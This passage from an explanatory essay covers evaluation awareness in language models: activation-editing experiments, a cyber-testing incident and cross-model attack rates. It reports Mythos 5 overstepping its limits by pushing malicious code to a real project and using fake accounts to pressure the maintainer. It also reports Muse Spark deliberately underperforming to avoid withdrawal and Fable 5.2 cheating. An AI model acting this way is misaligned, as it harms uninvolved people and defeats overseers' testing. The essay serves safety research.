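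Some of the evidence avoids that problem because it involves no edits. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 prompts. Among the runs in which the model did not mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the features have some connection with the model's behaviour in normal operation.

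The edits also had a larger effect on this earlier version than on the final one. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's conduct partly in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. Consistent with this, features for harmful AI personas became less active on such tests during training. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that Sonnet 4.5 would probably have failed a few of the invented scenarios if it had not represented them as tests. For more than 90 of the 100 prompts, no single edit showed that it would have failed.

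### Later models

When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, the edits again reduced stated awareness but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. This model's behaviour may have depended less on recognising tests, or the edits may have missed the representation it was using. Researchers can check how often such edits miss by trying them on models they have trained to act differently when they recognise an evaluation, like those described in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. If an edit cannot remove the difference in those models, its failure to change a production model is only weak evidence that the production model doesn't depend on recognising tests.

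It may be difficult to train a comparable model that never learns to recognise tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that stated awareness of being tested rose in Opus 4.5 to about the level of Sonnet 4.5, even though Anthropic had changed its training procedure. The speaker's team removed examples showing evaluation awareness from the data for a short training run, and awareness still rose.

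Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. The model's activations also largely distinguished tests from real use, but Anthropic had seen "only modest behavioral effects".

The rates are higher still in the newest models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true, and the figure does not show what the model would have done if it had not considered it.

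For its own measurement of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator review transcripts of automated audits using tools for interpreting the model's activations. An AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the activation readings connected evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes behaviour.

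The objection is a good one, because the judge's score contains a claim about use, but the judge, like a probe, only read the activations. A model that recognises a test also does not always behave better. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's model Muse Spark by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. Muse Spark stated more often than any other model Apollo had tested that it was in an evaluation, and it named Apollo in its reasoning. It still took covert actions, and it deliberately underperformed so that Meta would not withdraw it from use.

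### Telling the model the truth

Researchers can also change a model's prompt instead of editing its activations directly. The LessWrong user peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, a sister model of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

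The added line was true, so this resembles a correction experiment, and it suggests that Fable 5.2 would often have behaved well if it had recognised the test. But the line also reveals that someone is measuring the model's behaviour, which could hint at what the tester wants. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the comparison covers one task.

UK AISI ran a more thorough experiment of this kind after a serious incident. In July 2026, it had been testing models' hacking abilities with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off, according to its *Incident Report*. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts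 to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated and part of the exercise. So one explanation is that the model targeted the maintainer because it didn't represent them as a real person, and would have left them alone if it had.

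Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, the model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers made up to 16 edits to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the evaluation and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

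After about four edits to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This drop shows that text in the summary could change what the model did, so the 16 edits did not fail merely because the model ignored the summary.

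The answers suggest that Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as real but did not use this information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 had already given some evidence of a similar gap, reporting that the model's activations indicated that it represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. But because a question and a task are different inputs, the model could have represented the maintainer as real when answering and as simulated when attacking.

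Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing the task influenced its conclusions. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic found similar bias in its own incidents, in which Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. If this explanation is right, the false representation partly resulted from the plan to attack, and correcting that representation might not have stopped the attack.

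Changing the input shows what a model does with information it could really receive, without forcing its activations into an artificial state. But researchers can't control whether the model accepts the information. The unchanged attack rate therefore means either that Mythos 5 did not represent the maintainer as real during the attack, or that it did and attacked anyway.

Researchers could help separate these possibilities by editing the model's activations. They could weaken its representation of the maintainer as simulated while it was carrying out its plan, so that its reasoning about the evidence no longer interfered. If the attacks stopped and random edits of the same size had no effect, the misrepresentation probably contributed to the attacks. If the attacks continued after an edit that completely removed the representation, the model did not need it to attack. Neither result would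 necessarily apply to activations that the model produces from real inputs.

The incident also shows that "the situation is a test" is ambiguous. Mythos 5 correctly believed that it was in a test of hacking ability, and this belief may have made an attack more likely, since the targets in such tests are usually simulated. Recognising a test of its conduct would probably have made one less likely. The directions that Anthropic weakened in Sonnet 4.5 covered fiction, simulation and testing, so some of those edits may have changed a property other than the one that matters, or several properties with opposing effects.

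### The better scores of newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. When a model did not go through with an attack, they examined its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
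| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, but its reasoning suggests that it might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier. The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved differently on the real internet.

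Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better on the test, but they also recognised its purpose more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, although when asked afterwards it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45% of cases. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the newer models' results. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

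Comparing models can't settle this, because training changed much more than their ability to recognise tests. Researchers could test it more directly by weakening Opus 5.5's representation of an alignment test during these challenges, leaving its representation of the internet as real or simulated unchanged, and comparing the attack rate with the rate after random edits. An increase would suggest that the perfect score depended partly on recognising the test. If there were no increase, the result would be harder to interpret than in the experiment with the deleted files, because delivering malicious code takes many skilled steps and an edit that damaged the model's abilities could keep the attack rate at zero. Researchers would therefore have to check that the edited model could still solve the hacking challenges by permitted means.
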